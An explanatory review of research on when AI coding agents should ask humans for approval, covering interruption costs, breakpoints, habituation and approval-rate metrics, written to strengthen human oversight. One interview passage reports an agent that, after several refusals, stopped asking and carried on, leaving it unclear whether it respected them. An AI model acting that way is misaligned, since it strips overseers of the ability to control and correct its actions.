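# Timing an AI agent's requests for human approval so that people judge them carefully

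## What an approval request asks of an interrupted person

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps. It may edit files, run commands, operate other software or spend money. Many agents stop at certain steps and ask a person to allow or refuse what they propose to do next. This message is called an *approval request*, or a *permission prompt* if it covers a single action. It is meant to let the person catch mistakes such as deleting the wrong database or publishing a private file. How well the person does this may depend on when the request arrives. Researchers have studied this kind of timing for decades, mostly with pop-up messages and browser warnings rather than agents.

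Much of the newer work concerns coding agents, which write and change software on a developer's behalf. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how its coding agent, Claude Code, asks by default before it runs a command or modifies a file. In August 2026 the company replaced that default on several subscription plans with an automated check, which still refers some decisions to the user. Requests remain common across the field. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions.

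### One request from start to finish

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to get an old reporting tool running on a new server. This will take a while, so the developer starts fixing a bug in another program that puts the wrong date on some invoices. This is ordinary behaviour. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers working with their usual agents. The paper calls such periods "Wait", a stage that participants described as separate from monitoring. One participant used the time to plan and launch further work for agents, while another did other work or watched YouTube. The invoice bug is now the developer's *primary task*, the work a person is doing when a request arrives.

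Twelve minutes later, the agent stops and asks for permission to run `python3 setup.py`, a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).

To answer the approval request, the developer has to stop working on the bug. They have traced the wrong date through three functions, and they will forget some of this once they look away. The time between the alert and the moment a person turns to it is called the *interruption lag*. The person can use this time to memorize where they were.

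Then they have to recall what they told the agent to do and roughly how far it has got, because people judge requests largely by whether the action fits the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners, and 67.3% of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions said they were less likely to grant a request that did not match the task. A developer who has kept an eye on the agent has less to reconstruct, and 57% of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed said they watched the output and stepped in when needed. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) interviewed 17 developers and found that they also supervised agents by setting limits in advance, planning jointly with the agent and reviewing its work afterwards. Someone who relies on those methods will not have been following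 the agent's work when a request arrives in the middle of a run.

The person then has to read the request. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. Careful reading would not help much with this command, though. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) uses it as an example of a command that looks routine but, once approved, authorises any code the script contains. The prompt shows the command but not its effect on the files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products likewise consist of a raw command on a single line. Previews of what will change tend to come with file edits instead.

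So the developer must look beyond the line itself to judge the consequences, for example by opening the script or asking the agent why it needs to run it. Wu and colleagues contrast this with code review, where a developer inspects a finished change and can come back to it later. Approving an action means predicting its effects, which may never show up in the code. Sometimes the deciding fact lies outside the action, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out about agents in particular. For example, uploading a log file is harmless unless the agent copied customer records into it ten steps earlier.

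Developers who review code carefully do not seem to bring the same care to approving agent actions. Of the 105 respondents who told Wu and colleagues that they carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among the other developers the share was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant. These are self-reports, and approving a familiar, low-risk command without close review can be sensible. Still, the result suggests that inattention to prompts is not limited to careless people.

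When the developer answers, allowing the request takes one click, but refusing it may create more work because the agent will often look for another way to do the task. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, the agent stopped asking and carried on. The interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected those refusals.

Finally, the developer goes back to the invoices and tries to find their place. The *resumption lag* is the time between the end of an interruption and the first action back on the primary task.

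### The user as supervisor

The developer in this episode wants the reporting tool to work, and every refusal delays it. They are also the only safeguard against a bad command. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, count this double role among the things that discussions of human oversight miss. While pursuing their own goal with the agent, a user also has to grant permissions, check the agent's choices, judge whether each step is safe and foresee what might follow. To do this properly at each request, they argue, a user would need to assess the decision as an expert in the task would, while keeping track of the agent's plan, current state and earlier actions. Current interfaces do not support this work. Their larger claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer", by which they mean that extended use of automation wears down the attention and skill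 that supervision needs.

This position paper reports no experiment of its own. It draws on decades of automation research, along with early studies and self-reports from people who use agents. One objection it considers is that users will adapt, much as they learned how far to trust a search engine. Its reply is that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is running. This is partly convincing for permission prompts, since a user can ignore a bad search result but may not be able to recover a deleted file. Whether practice makes people better or worse at approving requests still needs to be measured.

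The pull between the two roles appears in interviews. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver. One remedy that Mitchell and colleagues list is to give the approval to somebody who does not benefit from it. This would remove the conflict of interest, but the request would go to a person who remembers even less of the task.

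### Harm to the work and harm to the judgement

Even if the developer answers correctly, the interruption harms the work they were doing. The invoice bug takes longer to fix, or they resume at the wrong function and introduce a mistake. This harm is separate from the quality of their judgement on the request, which is whether they were right to allow or refuse it.

Most research on interruptions has measured only the harm to the interrupted work: how long people take over the primary task, how many errors they make in it, and how long they need to resume it. A few laboratory studies had timed the interrupting task before Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016) wrote in *More Harm Than Good?* that nobody had examined how the clash between two tasks affects the interrupting one. But those times don't show whether the answers were good. This omission matters little for phone calls and chat messages,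 but a great deal for security warnings and approval requests, where the main concern is how well the person answers.

The mechanism Jenkins and colleagues had in mind is *dual-task interference*, the loss of performance when two tasks compete for the same mental resources. Psychologists explain it with two models. In the capacity-sharing model, people divide a limited mental capacity among their tasks, so a developer who reads the prompt while still holding three functions in mind has less capacity for the prompt. In the bottleneck model, certain mental operations can serve only one task at a time, so the other task is delayed or done less well. The developer might then have to stop thinking about the bug before they could recall what the agent was for. Jenkins and colleagues add a case in which a person does switch to the message but expects to go straight back, and so never commits much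 effort to it.

There is limited evidence of this among users of coding agents. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding to handle also agreed more strongly that they sometimes approved generated code they did not fully understand. The correlation was weak (0.22, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and it concerns approving code rather than actions. Because the survey was taken at one point in time, it also cannot show which came first.

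The least disruptive time to ask for approval isn't necessarily when a person will judge the request most carefully. A developer who has fixed the bug and is about to stop work for the evening may answer carelessly, even though the request interrupts nothing. If the request comes while they are working in the same files as the agent, it breaks their train of thought, but they know what `setup.py` does and can use that knowledge to judge the request.

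### Why an approval rate does not measure care

Companies that run agents can easily count how often users click "allow". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users allow 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. An approval rate alone doesn't measure how carefully people review requests.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. One reviewer pays no attention and refuses 30 requests at random, including an average of 0.3 dangerous ones. Another refuses all 10 dangerous requests, plus 20 harmless ones out of caution. Both approve 97% of requests, but they differ in their *catch rate*, which is the share of requests deserving refusal that a reviewer refuses.

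| Reviewer | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses 30 at random | 0.3 on average | 29.7 on average | 97% | 3% |
| Refuses every dangerous request and 20 others | 10 | 20 | 97% | 100% |
| Refuses only the dangerous requests | 10 | 0 | 99% | 100% |

The perfect reviewer in the last row has the *highest* approval rate of the three. The reason is simple arithmetic. If *d* is the share of requests that are dangerous, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses, then

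approval rate = 1 − [*d* × *c* + (1 − *d*) × *f*].

With *d* at 1%, raising the catch rate from zero to 100% lowers the approval rate by only one percentage point. The approval rate otherwise depends almost entirely on how people treat harmless requests. A change in the approval rate between morning and evening, or between a user's first week and their tenth, could therefore mean that people became less careful, they stopped refusing harmless commands, or the agent made better proposals.

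The catch rate can also mislead without *f*, because a reviewer who refuses everything scores 100%. It is also hard to observe in ordinary use. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, a session of 50 prompts contains 0.5 dangerous requests on average, and often no one knows afterwards which requests were dangerous. Experimenters therefore plant a request they know to be bad and see whether people refuse it, a check that Mitchell and colleagues also recommend for workplaces.

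### Three things that "timing" can mean

Suppose the approval prompt for `python3 setup.py` was the developer's forty-first that day, arrived while they were working on the invoice bug, and came just before the agent installed anything on the server. Each of these facts about timing belongs to a different body of research.

One consideration is the person's state when the request arrives. The central idea is the *breakpoint*, a boundary between two units of work. A coarse breakpoint lies between whole tasks, such as after a developer has fixed a bug and saved the result. A fine breakpoint lies between small steps within a task, such as after they finish reading one function. A system that can detect breakpoints can practise *deferral*, holding a message back until a better moment. The risk is that the better moment never comes. *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness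 with Interruption* (Achlioptas and Horvitz, 2005) studies *bounded deferral*, in which the system holds an alert while the user is busy, but only up to a maximum wait.

How carefully a person judges a request can depend on how many requests came before it. *Habituation* is the decline in attention to a message that a person has seen many times, and it can set in even when the person is fresh. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Tiredness from a long run of decisions has a similar effect, and in practice the two are hard to distinguish. Either would mean that each extra request reduces the care given to later ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models the reviewer's attention as limited and finds that a system that sends a person five hundred actions a day to review can be less safe than one that sends five.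 This result comes from modelling alone, without human reviewers.

A *checkpoint* is a point in an agent's task at which it stops for a person to check the work, so its timing depends on the agent's progress rather than the person's schedule. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 65% wanted the agent to stop before it touched code that is critical, runs in production or affects security, and 57% wanted it to stop when its instructions were unclear. An early checkpoint can keep the agent from building on a mistake, while a later one gives the person more finished work to look at. If an action can't be undone, the agent has to ask for approval before taking it, whatever the person is doing.

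Changing one of these factors usually changes another. If the agent holds its question until the developer has finished with the invoices, the question arrives at a coarse breakpoint, but four others may have piled up by then, or the agent may have sat idle for half an hour. If the agent kept working on other parts of the job while it waited, the developer has more to recall before judging the command.

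## Experiments on interrupting people between tasks

In 1986, Yoshiro Miyata and Donald Norman proposed that a message may do less harm if it arrives when a person has finished one piece of work and not yet begun the next. They reasoned that finishing a task frees the mental resources it occupied, and that for a moment no other task is using them yet. On this account, the developer with the invoice bug is easier to interrupt just after saving a working fix than while following the date from one function to the next.

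In most tests of the idea, a person works on a primary task at a computer, a second task appears at a moment the experimenter has chosen, and the experimenter measures how the interruption harms performance on the first task.

### Pop-ups during a task and after it

Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, gave 50 people six kinds of short task, such as adding four numbers in their heads, counting the repeats of a word in a table and answering questions about a passage. Each task took about 30 seconds. Participants also had to respond to pop-ups, which took about 20 seconds each, by either picking the best headline for a news summary or deciding what to do with some shares after a news flash. Half of the participants saw the pop-ups about midway through a task, and the other half saw the same pop-ups between tasks, so both groups had the same amount to do.

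| Measure | Pop-ups during tasks | Pop-ups between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per task | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Annoyance at receiving a pop-up (scale from 1 to 25) | 11.4 | 7.3 |
| Rise in anxiety over the session (scale from 20 to 80) | 11.7 | 6.3 |

The effect on speed is less clear than the effect on errors. People who got pop-ups mid-task took longer on interrupted tasks than on uninterrupted ones, not counting the time they spent on the pop-up itself. The slowdown ranged from 3% for filling in a form to 27% for counting words. People who got pop-ups between tasks showed no such slowdown. But the two groups' completion times did not differ significantly, which Bailey and Konstan attributed to large differences in speed between individuals.

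People in the mid-task group made more mistakes even on tasks that no pop-up interrupted. Their interrupted tasks had no more mistakes than their uninterrupted ones. Bailey and Konstan suggest that people were keeping some attention in reserve for the next pop-up, or that the effects of earlier ones lingered. If the first explanation is right, an agent that might ask for approval at any moment harms the developer's work even when it isn't asking.

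People also needed time to clear their minds after finishing a task. The harder the primary task, the more a pop-up annoyed them, even if they had already finished it. One participant wanted a break after a difficult task before dealing with anything else. So the best moment for a request may be slightly after the breakpoint.

Two years earlier, in *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey had tried the idea on tasks closer to office work: correcting a document, summarising a news clip and finding a publication on the web. To locate the breakpoints, they showed recordings of the tasks to 25 people and asked them to list the large and small steps they saw. Agreement between observers ranged from 60% to 80%. Adamczyk and Bailey predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be between steps that most observers had identified, such as just after correcting a spelling mistake, and that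 the worst would be in the middle of an action, such as while typing the correction.

Sixteen students then did each kind of task four times, with a pop-up at the best moment, at the worst, at a random moment or not at all. The pop-up filled the screen, and they had to choose a headline for a news story. The students reported 56% more annoyance and 49% more frustration at the worst moments than at the best. They also rated the software as more respectful of their work when it interrupted them at the best moments.

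A real system would replace interruptions at arbitrary moments, though, and the evidence that the best moments are better than random ones is weaker. Time pressure was the only rating that differed reliably between the two. Some of the harm at the worst moments also came from the display. In the news-clip task, the pop-up covered the video while it was playing, which a small prompt in the corner of the screen would not have done, and many students turned the sound down so that they could read.

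### Some breakpoints are better than others

Adamczyk and Bailey found no effect on resumption lag, but their software logged events only to the nearest second. Iqbal and Bailey (2005) did find an effect in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, where they measured the lag up to the first action that advanced the primary task.

The 12 participants planned routes, edited documents and sorted emails. The researchers had earlier recorded the pupil size of people doing such tasks, because it reflects mental effort. They used these recordings to pick the boundaries between steps where effort was lowest and highest. In route planning, people copied distances and fares from a map into a table. The high-effort boundary came between reading a figure off the map and typing it in. The low-effort boundary came when both routes were complete and people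 only had to choose between them.

People took 2.1 seconds to resume work after an interruption at the low-effort boundary, 6.7 seconds at the high-effort boundary and 5.7 seconds at a random moment. Annoyance differed in the same direction, but the differences were not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

A gap of 4.6 seconds is small, adding up to less than four minutes over 50 permission prompts. The result matters more as evidence that breakpoints differ, since both interruptions came at boundaries between steps and one still delayed people three times as long as the other. A system that waits for any boundary might interrupt a developer who is trying to remember a number.

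Iqbal and Bailey (2006), in *Leveraging Characteristics of Task Structure to Predict the Cost of Interruption*, looked for a way to rank boundaries without an eye-tracker. They collected 360 resumption lags from 12 people at ten boundaries in each of three tasks. Their model predicts how disruptive an interruption will be from three features: how high the boundary is in the task's structure, how much the person must remember across it, and how hard the next step is. For the developer, it would predict less disruption after the whole bug is fixed than between reading two functions, and more disruption when the next job is hard.

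### How software can detect a breakpoint

In all these experiments, either a person watched the participant's screen and triggered the pop-up by hand, or the task was so simple that its end was obvious. A working system has to detect breakpoints in whatever the user is doing.

*Understanding and Developing Models for Detecting and Differentiating Breakpoints during Interactive Tasks* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2007) used recordings that six people made of their real work, with at least an hour each of writing, image editing or programming. Twenty-four observers watched the videos and marked 3,074 breakpoints, which they sorted into coarse, medium and fine. Switching to a music player or checking email usually counted as coarse. Opening another source file in the same project was medium, and smaller changes of action within the content were fine. Coding assistants can also use commits, which developers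 make to record finished changes in a project's history, as a sign of a breakpoint.

The next step was to train a program on such examples. *Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) describes a system that holds notifications until it detects a breakpoint.

1. The system logs keystrokes, mouse actions and the opening and closing of windows. Plug-ins for particular programs add events such as finishing a line of code or completing a build.
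2. For training, it takes the 30 seconds of events before each breakpoint that an observer marked, along with a random sample of moments that nobody marked.
3. A statistical model learns which patterns of events tend to precede a breakpoint.
4. While the user works, the system checks the last 30 seconds of activity every few seconds and decides whether the user has reached a breakpoint, and of what size.
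5. An application that wants to show a notification states what size of breakpoint it will wait for and for how long. Oasis signals when a suitable one arrives or the time runs out.

The system works without information about what the task is, but this makes it less accurate. On the programming data used to develop them, the models found 71% of coarse breakpoints, 84% of medium ones and 96% of fine ones in cross-validation (testing on portions left out of training). When six new people ran the system during their own work, its breakpoints agreed with theirs only 43% of the time in programming and 40% in diagram drawing. It was even worse at telling coarse, medium and fine breakpoints apart. Iqbal and Bailey had trained the default models on data from just six people, so a larger sample might have helped.

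For the main test, the researchers retrained the models to detect breakpoints without classifying them by size. The retrained models found 59% of breakpoints in programming and 52% in diagram drawing. Sixteen students then spent about two hours either writing image filters or designing a leisure space, and each received 16 notifications. Oasis delivered some immediately and held the others until the next breakpoint.

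Holding notifications until a breakpoint reduced frustration by 20%, and people acknowledged them 25% faster. The average delay was about 90 seconds. These results are encouraging because the detector missed roughly half of the breakpoints. The students could also work however they liked, whereas in most of the earlier experiments the researchers had chosen the steps of the task in advance.

The students preferred to get messages about their current task at a fine or medium breakpoint, while they were still thinking about it. General news could wait for a coarse breakpoint, when they had left the task. By the same logic, an agent could ask about a file the developer is editing at the next small pause, and hold a question about the reporting tool on the server until the developer has fixed the invoice bug. These are only preferences, and not everyone wants messages held back. Chang and colleagues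 (2023) used diaries and interviews to study 34 smartphone users, and found many reasons why people deal with notifications during a task.

Waiting for a better breakpoint takes time. In the recordings from 2007, the average wait after a fine breakpoint was just under two minutes for the next fine one, three minutes for a medium one and seven minutes for a coarse one. The waits varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost ten minutes for coarse breakpoints, so a few must have been very long.

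Oasis includes a rule for deciding whether to hold out for a coarser breakpoint. It looks at how often, in past recordings, a coarser one followed within the time remaining:

P(coarser breakpoint within *X* seconds) = past cases in which one followed within *X* seconds ÷ all past cases.

Suppose the user has reached a medium breakpoint and 50 seconds remain. If a coarse breakpoint followed within 50 seconds in 14 of 40 earlier cases, the estimated probability that one will follow in time is 35%. This is below a threshold of 50%, so the system would deliver the notification now. Iqbal and Bailey did not test this policy on users.

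### Weighing the interruption against the delay

Oasis lets each application set how long a message can wait. From the late 1990s onwards, Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, had instead built systems that estimated the harm of an interruption and compared it with the harm of delay. According to Iqbal and Bailey, these systems used desktop activity, calendars, and sometimes sights and sounds from the office. A Bayesian network, which turns such evidence into probabilities, then inferred where the person's attention was.

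The system can't be sure what the person is doing, so it averages over the possibilities. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities of the person's possible states, and *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are the costs of interrupting in each state, then

expected cost of interrupting now = *p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + …

The system interrupts if the expected harm of interrupting now is less than the expected harm of waiting. The harm of waiting has to include the later interruption, since the message still needs an answer.

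Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer is concentrating on the invoice bug and would lose 8 minutes of work if interrupted, a 30% chance that they are making a routine edit and would lose 3 minutes, and a 20% chance that they are idle and would lose nothing. The expected loss is 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.9 minutes. If waiting would lose 2 minutes in all, the agent should wait. Then the developer stops typing and opens a music player, and the probabilities change to 10%, 20% and 70%. The expected loss from interrupting drops to 1.4 minutes, and the agent should ask.

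The rule can handle both urgent and trivial messages, which a fixed policy of waiting for breakpoints cannot. But somebody has to estimate how harmful each outcome would be, and a wrong estimate leads to a wrong decision. Iqbal and Bailey also objected in 2010 that no experiment had yet shown that interruptions were less disruptive at the moments these systems chose.

Bounded deferral is simpler because it needs only a maximum wait and a way to tell when the person is free. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani studied such policies in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (2005), and the time limit in Oasis works similarly.

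A small example shows what the limit does. Suppose the developer loses 6 minutes when interrupted in the middle of the invoice bug and 1 minute when interrupted at a breakpoint. The agent is idle while it waits, and each idle minute counts as a quarter of a minute of the developer's time. Out of ten requests, six arise two minutes before the next breakpoint, two arise four minutes before, and two arise half an hour before.

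With a maximum wait of five minutes, the time lost is 1.5 minutes for each of the first six requests and 2 minutes for each of the next two. The last two reach the limit and interrupt the developer anyway, and the time lost is 7.25 minutes for each. The average is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 7.25 = 2.75 minutes.

| Maximum wait | Requests that still interrupt mid-task | Average cost per request |
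|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes (ask at once) | 10 of 10 | 6.00 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 4 of 10 | 3.60 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 2 of 10 | 2.75 minutes |
| No limit | 0 of 10 | 3.00 minutes |

A time limit that is too short loses most of the benefit. With no limit, every request reaches a breakpoint, but the agent sometimes sits idle for half an hour. The five-minute limit does better than either, but the requests that run out of time reach people in the middle of long stretches of unbroken work, which the averages don't show.

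The rule counts only the disruption to work and the delay, but a wrong answer to an approval request also does harm. For example, if 1% of requests are dangerous and each one wrongly approved takes 1,000 minutes to repair, a developer who misses half of the dangerous requests mid-task loses an average of 5 minutes per request to repairs. If the developer misses only a fifth at breakpoints, the average there is 2 minutes, which gives the agent another reason to wait. If the developer were more careless at breakpoints than mid-task, bad approvals would be a reason not to wait. To use the rule for approvals, a designer would need to know what share of dangerous requests the developer catches at each kind of moment.

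### One interruption or three

An agent usually asks for approval more than once, so the number of interruptions could matter as well as their timing. Powers (2019), in *Examining the Effect of Interruptions at Different Breakpoints and Frequencies*, varied both. Undergraduates planned a trip in three parts: choosing a rental car, writing an itinerary and picking a restaurant. Powers broke each part down into a hierarchy of steps to find its coarse and fine breakpoints. Every student did one part uninterrupted, one with interruptions at coarse breakpoints and one with interruptions at fine breakpoints. Half of the design used one interruption in each interrupted part, and the other half used three.

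The first of Powers's three predictions was that interruptions at fine breakpoints would be more disruptive, because people have more of the unfinished task to remember there. This largely held. Students took longer to resume after interruptions at fine breakpoints and reported more mental workload and frustration. Interruptions at coarse breakpoints were about as harmless as no interruption.

Powers's other two predictions were that three interruptions would harm performance more than one, and that the extra harm would be greatest at fine breakpoints. Both failed, as the number of interruptions had no effect on performance. Powers and Scerbo (2023) later published the experiment in *Human Factors*.

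This suggests that when an agent has only a few questions, their timing within the task matters more than whether there are one or three. The result doesn't extend to dozens of permission prompts a day, because three interruptions are too few for habituation to set in. The experiment also measured harm to the trip planning, whereas the worry about frequent prompts is that people stop reading them.

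### Interruptions in a real office

Laboratory participants do assigned tasks, and the experimenter usually tells them to get back to work as fast as they can. In *Resumption Lag at Interruptible Timing might not be short in Actual Environment*, Tanaka, Taatgen and colleagues (2014) tested whether the laboratory findings hold without those instructions. They installed logging software on the computers of 16 office workers, including engineers, clerical staff and managers, and recorded each person's ordinary work for 14 days, more than 930 hours in total.

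Workers occasionally saw a window in which they rated how interruptible they were, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). It appeared either when they switched applications, which served as a rough sign of a breakpoint, or after they had used a single application for more than five minutes. The researchers measured how long workers took to make their first keystroke, click or other action after leaving the window.

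In the office, as in the laboratory, the average lag was shorter after an interruption at an application switch (3.8 seconds) than after one during continuous use (4.6 seconds). A switch without an interruption took 3.6 seconds, so interrupting at a switch added only 0.2 seconds on average. Workers also rated themselves as slightly more interruptible at switches. But interruptions at switches lengthened the lag when the worker seemed to be starting a task, which the researchers inferred from an increase in open windows, and not when the worker seemed to be ending one.

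Tanaka and colleagues also sorted the lags by the workers' own ratings. The lag was shortest, at 3.8 seconds, when people called themselves completely uninterruptible, compared with 4.5 seconds at a rating of 4 and 4.3 seconds at a rating of 5. The pattern was stronger among eleven university students in a laboratory. The researchers had expected people to resume fastest after the interruptions they minded least.

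Tanaka and colleagues suggest that motivation might explain the pattern, because people absorbed in their work hurry back to it and people who don't mind a chat take longer to resume. They thought that different attitudes to the job might also explain why the pattern was stronger among students than among employees. They call this speculation, and they did not measure motivation. They also note that the interrupted work did not depend heavily on memory, which may have made the effects smaller. The software could not detect reading or thinking, so a worker who went straight back to studying a document would have seemed slow to resume.

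If the explanation is right, a short resumption lag can mean either that the interruption caused little disruption or that the person was in a hurry to get away from it. Someone who hurried away after approving a command may not have judged it carefully.

### What happened to the interrupting message

None of these studies measured how well people handled the interrupting message. Bailey and Konstan counted errors only in the primary tasks, as did the trip-planning experiment. The researchers recorded little about the message besides its timing.

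| Study | What the message asked for | What the researchers recorded about the response |
|---|---|---|
| Adamczyk and Bailey | A headline for a news story | Time taken; the moment made no significant difference |
| Bailey and Konstan | A headline or a decision about shares | Time taken; about 15% shorter mid-task |
| Iqbal and Bailey, 2005 | A headline for a news story | No measure reported |
| Iqbal and Bailey, 2006 | A decision about shares | No measure reported |
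| Iqbal and Bailey, test of Oasis | Acknowledgement of a notification | Time until the person acknowledged it; 25% shorter at breakpoints |
| Tanaka and colleagues | A rating of one's own interruptibility | The rating, which has no right answer |

The two differences in speed are compatible because they concern different intervals. In the Oasis test, people at a breakpoint were quicker to turn to the message. In the experiment by Bailey and Konstan, people had to turn to it immediately, and those in the middle of a task then spent less time on it. A busy person could well put off a message and then rush through it.

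People spent an average of 15.5 seconds on a decision about shares when it interrupted a task and 18.6 seconds when it came between tasks, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. This is the closest any of the experiments comes to measuring the quality of people's judgement. Bailey and Konstan think people decided faster mid-task because they wanted to get back to what they had been doing. Whether they also chose worse is unknown. The decisions about shares had no correct answer, but the headlines offered for each news summary included the original, so the researchers could have compared how often people picked it during and between tasks. They left both kinds of pop-up out of their error analysis.

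## Resumption time and errors after an interruption

After the developer answers the agent's request, they have to go back to the invoice bug and work out where they were. How long this takes, and how often they get it wrong, depends partly on how well they remember what they were about to do. The same is true when the interrupted work is a review, such as when a second agent asks for approval while the developer is still reading the first agent's script. A lapse of memory could then lead to a bad approval.

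### How an interrupted goal fades and comes back

Altmann and Trafton (2002) set out the theory behind many of the later experiments in *Memory for goals*. They define a goal as a person's mental representation of something they intend to do, such as checking how the third function sets the invoice date. They treat goals as ordinary memories, which fade and compete with one another. Earlier theories often assumed that the mind keeps unfinished goals in a stack, so that finishing the newest one reliably brings back the one before it. Under those theories, the developer would return to the right place every time.

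1. While the developer concentrates on a goal, they bring it to mind over and over. This raises its *activation*, a measure of how readily it comes to mind.
2. When the request takes their attention, they stop doing this, and the activation falls.
3. They also form new goals, such as working out what `setup.py` does. The most active goal directs what a person does next, so the newer goals now get in the way of the older one. The theory calls the expected activation of the strongest competitor the *interference level*.
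4. Afterwards, the developer notices something they associate with the old goal, such as a line in the third function. This cue adds to the goal's activation and lifts it above its competitors. The cue works only if the developer had it and the goal in mind together before the interruption.

Leaving cues aside, the activation *m* of a goal is

*m* = ln(*n* / √*T*),

where *n* is the number of times the person has brought the goal to mind and *T* is the number of seconds since they formed it.

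Suppose the developer concentrates on the third function for two seconds before the request arrives. Altmann and Trafton assume that people can bring a goal to mind every tenth of a second, so *n* is 20 and the activation is ln(20 / √2) = 2.65. During the interruption, *n* stays at 20 while *T* grows. Three seconds before returning to the bug, the developer forms a last goal related to the request and concentrates on it for two seconds. When they return, that goal's activation is ln(20 / √3) = 2.45.

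| On returning to the bug | After 3 seconds away | After 40 seconds away |
|---|---|---|
| Time since forming the old goal (*T*) | 5 seconds | 42 seconds |
| Activation of the old goal | 2.19 | 1.13 |
| Activation of the newest competing goal | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Extra activation needed from a cue | 0.26 | 1.32 |

After the longer interruption, the cue has to add about five times as much activation. The goal's activation falls fastest at the start, by 0.46 in the first three seconds and by only 1.06 in the next 37. In practice, activation also fluctuates at random, so the person sometimes retrieves the weaker goal.

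The formula also implies that a person who concentrates on the request for longer will find it harder to get back to the bug, because the competing goal has a higher *n*. Judging a request carefully may therefore disrupt the interrupted work more than clicking carelessly would.

A simulation based on the theory matched the times and errors of people solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving disks between pegs while remembering several unfinished moves. Altmann and Trafton had no new data on interruptions but predicted that people would resume faster if they could prepare during the interruption lag.

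### Preparing to return

Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, tested this prediction with 17 employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory. They played a game in which they planned tank missions, deciding how much fuel and ammunition each tank should carry. Every so often, the computer switched them for about 30 seconds to a simulated radar screen, where they classified objects as hostile or neutral. Eight participants got a warning eight seconds before each switch, and the other nine got none. Everyone talked aloud as they worked, so the researchers could hear when they were preparing to return to the game.

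The warned group prepared for an average of 13.5 of their 30 interruptions, compared with 3.1 in the other group. They more often noted what to do next than what they had just done. For example, one person planned to adjust a tank's ammunition when they returned to the task.

The group that got a warning resumed faster than the other group in the first of three sessions, but by the second the difference was no longer reliable, because the other group had improved with practice. Even in the first session, the warning saved only about four seconds, and the game's controls froze during the eight-second warning. A warning like this takes more time than it saves unless people can keep working during it.

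Trafton and colleagues also recorded how well people did the interrupting task, which the experiments on breakpoints had not done. Average accuracy on the radar screen was between 82% and 90% in every session, and the warning made no reliable difference. But each group had only eight or nine people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

In *Task Interruption*, Altmann and Trafton tested 96 students on the same two tasks. The students took an average of 3.8 seconds to make their first action after an interruption, compared with the usual 1.9 seconds between actions. This delay of about two seconds hardly matters in an office but could matter in a cockpit.

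These experiments also tested whether cues help. During the interruption lag, half of the students could still see the game and the other half saw a blank screen. This made no difference to how fast they resumed when the lag was two or four seconds. The difference was borderline with six seconds and reliable only with eight, although Trafton and colleagues had expected one or two seconds of preparation to be enough. Oddly, longer lags seemed to slow down the students with the blank screen rather than speed up the others. Altmann and Trafton wondered whether the students with the blank screen had got bored.

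Other experiments give clearer support for cues. In *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption*, Hodgetts and Jones interrupted people who were solving the Tower of London puzzle. People resumed faster if they could take in visual cues just before the interruption, and more slowly if those cues were changed during it. An agent that edits a file the developer has open could similarly slow them down by changing the lines they would have used to find their place.

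A marker may help interrupted readers more than a warning. In *The time-course of recovery from interruption during reading*, Cane, Cauchard and Weger tracked people's eye movements as they read and were interrupted by a spoken news story. Extra time before they had to respond to the story did not help them resume reading, but a visual mark where they had stopped helped substantially. Reviewing an approval request often means reading a script or a list of changes, so a similar mark may help reviewers.

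### Longer and more demanding interruptions

The theory predicts that people will take longer to resume after a long interruption, and that most of the increase will come early. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, tested this with students who were programming a simulated video recorder. Every few seconds, the computer switched them to following a moving aeroplane with the mouse. In one experiment, these interruptions lasted between 3 and 58 seconds. A logarithmic curve fitted the average resumption lags almost perfectly:

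resumption lag in milliseconds = 1,032 + 189.4 × ln(length of the interruption in seconds).

The resumption lag was 1.24 seconds after a 3-second interruption, 1.52 seconds after 13 seconds and 1.80 seconds after 58 seconds. The increase began to level off somewhere between 13 and 23 seconds. Monk and colleagues think this helps explain why Gillie and Broadbent found no harm from interruptions of 30 seconds and nearly three minutes in their 1989 study, since most of the forgetting would have happened within 30 seconds.

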